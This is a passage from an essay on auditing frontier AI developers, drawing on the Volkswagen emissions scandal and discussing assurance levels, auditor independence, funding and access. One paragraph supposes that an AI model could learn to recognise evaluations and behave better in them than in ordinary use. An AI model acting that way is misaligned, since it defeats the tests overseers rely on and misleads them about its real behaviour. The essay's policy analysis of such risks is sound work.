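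Volkswagen's diesel cars passed US emissions tests because their software recognised the test from clues such as speed and steering wheel position, and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. The US Environmental Protection Agency made the deception public in September 2015, and Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

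The first clear evidence came from a small team at West Virginia University, working for a non-profit research group, that used portable equipment to measure emissions from three diesel cars on the road. The two Volkswagens emitted far more than they should have. The university had no power to approve or recall a car, but its results led regulators to run their own tests and question the company for more than a year. Since 2017 the EU has also required new types of car to pass an emissions test on the road.

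Independent AI platforms could likewise give the AI Office a reason to investigate a model that behaves worse in ordinary use than in its official evaluation.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to cheat emissions tests, but an AI model might learn during training to recognise tests and behave better in them without anyone planning it. Searching the developer's emails for evidence of fraud wouldn't reveal this. A realistic test might, but such a test is much harder to build for a capable model than for a car, because the model may understand enough about its surroundings to distinguish the test from real use.

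### Levels of assurance for AI

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) tries to apply lessons from other industries to the companies with the most capable models. It recommends that auditors examine the whole company, including its security, decision-making and the models it uses only internally. It also proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

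At the first level, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly report on a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this as the minimum for all frontier AI. They want the leading developers to reach the second level soon, where the auditor sees more confidential information, takes less on trust and looks at risks across the company. An auditor can rule out serious deception only at the fourth level, and they say neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. An auditor today therefore can't promise to catch an AI company that deceives its auditor as PIP did.

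The levels would at least make it harder to present a modest check as a thorough one. A leaderboard that tests models through the public API would probably not reach even the first level. An audit's conclusions would expire when something important changed, such as the model or its safeguards.

To protect independence, Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, standardise their contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient one, and impose waiting periods on people who move between auditing and industry. They also want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that has overseen American accounting firms since the 2002 reforms. That body can investigate accountants and decide who may audit public companies, but the companies still choose and pay their auditors. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay, though none of the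 eight next steps they list would change who does. (Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models or could sell audits.)

An assessor's independence can also conflict with helping the developer. Kim and colleagues prefer "assurance", which means working constructively with a developer throughout a system's life, to auditing, which looks for violations afterwards. Assurance could find problems while they are still easy to fix. But an assessor who spends a year helping A improve its safeguards will find it hard to conclude that they don't work. It would be safer for one organisation to advise A and another to judge the result, though A may not be able to find two.

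### Cost, access and the supply of auditors

Better audits cost more. The new fee in Gujarat was nearly twice the old one, not counting the back-checks. A company with billions in revenue could easily afford a similar increase, but a small developer of hiring software might not be able to.

The companies can pay for audits without choosing the auditor. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, distinguishes between paying for evaluations, which it says AI companies arguably should do, and carrying them out, which creates a conflict of interest. A levy on developers could finance a central fund like Gujarat's, and a public body could assign the auditors. That body would need enough expertise to recognise a good auditor, and developers would no doubt lobby over the size of the levy.

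Access to sensitive information is a more difficult objection. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see model internals, training records and safety decisions, and to interview staff. To limit leaks, they suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material. For some weapons risks, the evaluator may need classified information that private firms struggle to obtain. Thurnherr and colleagues cite a comparison of nine auditing systems in other industries, in which public bodies tended to do more of the work when the risks were high and the information was sensitive. The comparison also suggested that too much public involvement could make the system less efficient.

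Anyone can rent a car and measure its exhaust, but an AI developer can close the account of an uninvited researcher who probes its model for dangerous behaviour, or threaten to sue. Many speakers at an October 2024 workshop, described by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, wanted "safe harbors", legal protections for outsiders who test in good faith. Brundage and colleagues also support them, provided testers follow established practices.

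There may also be too few auditors. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said at the workshop that the field lacked a clear way to tell which evaluators were trustworthy in which areas. Accreditation could help, but it doesn't train new auditors, and a rushed scheme might approve people who aren't ready. Waiting periods shrink the supply further, because the people who know the most about frontier models have often just left a frontier developer.

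If outside testing under the EU's Code took 2,400 working days a year, as estimated earlier, repeating a fifth of the tests would take another 480 days, which is the work of slightly more than two extra teams. That seems affordable, and easier to arrange than assigning every auditor at random. But Duflo and colleagues warn that such back-checks on their own give auditors only a weak incentive to be honest. As long as companies choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still helps an auditor get work.
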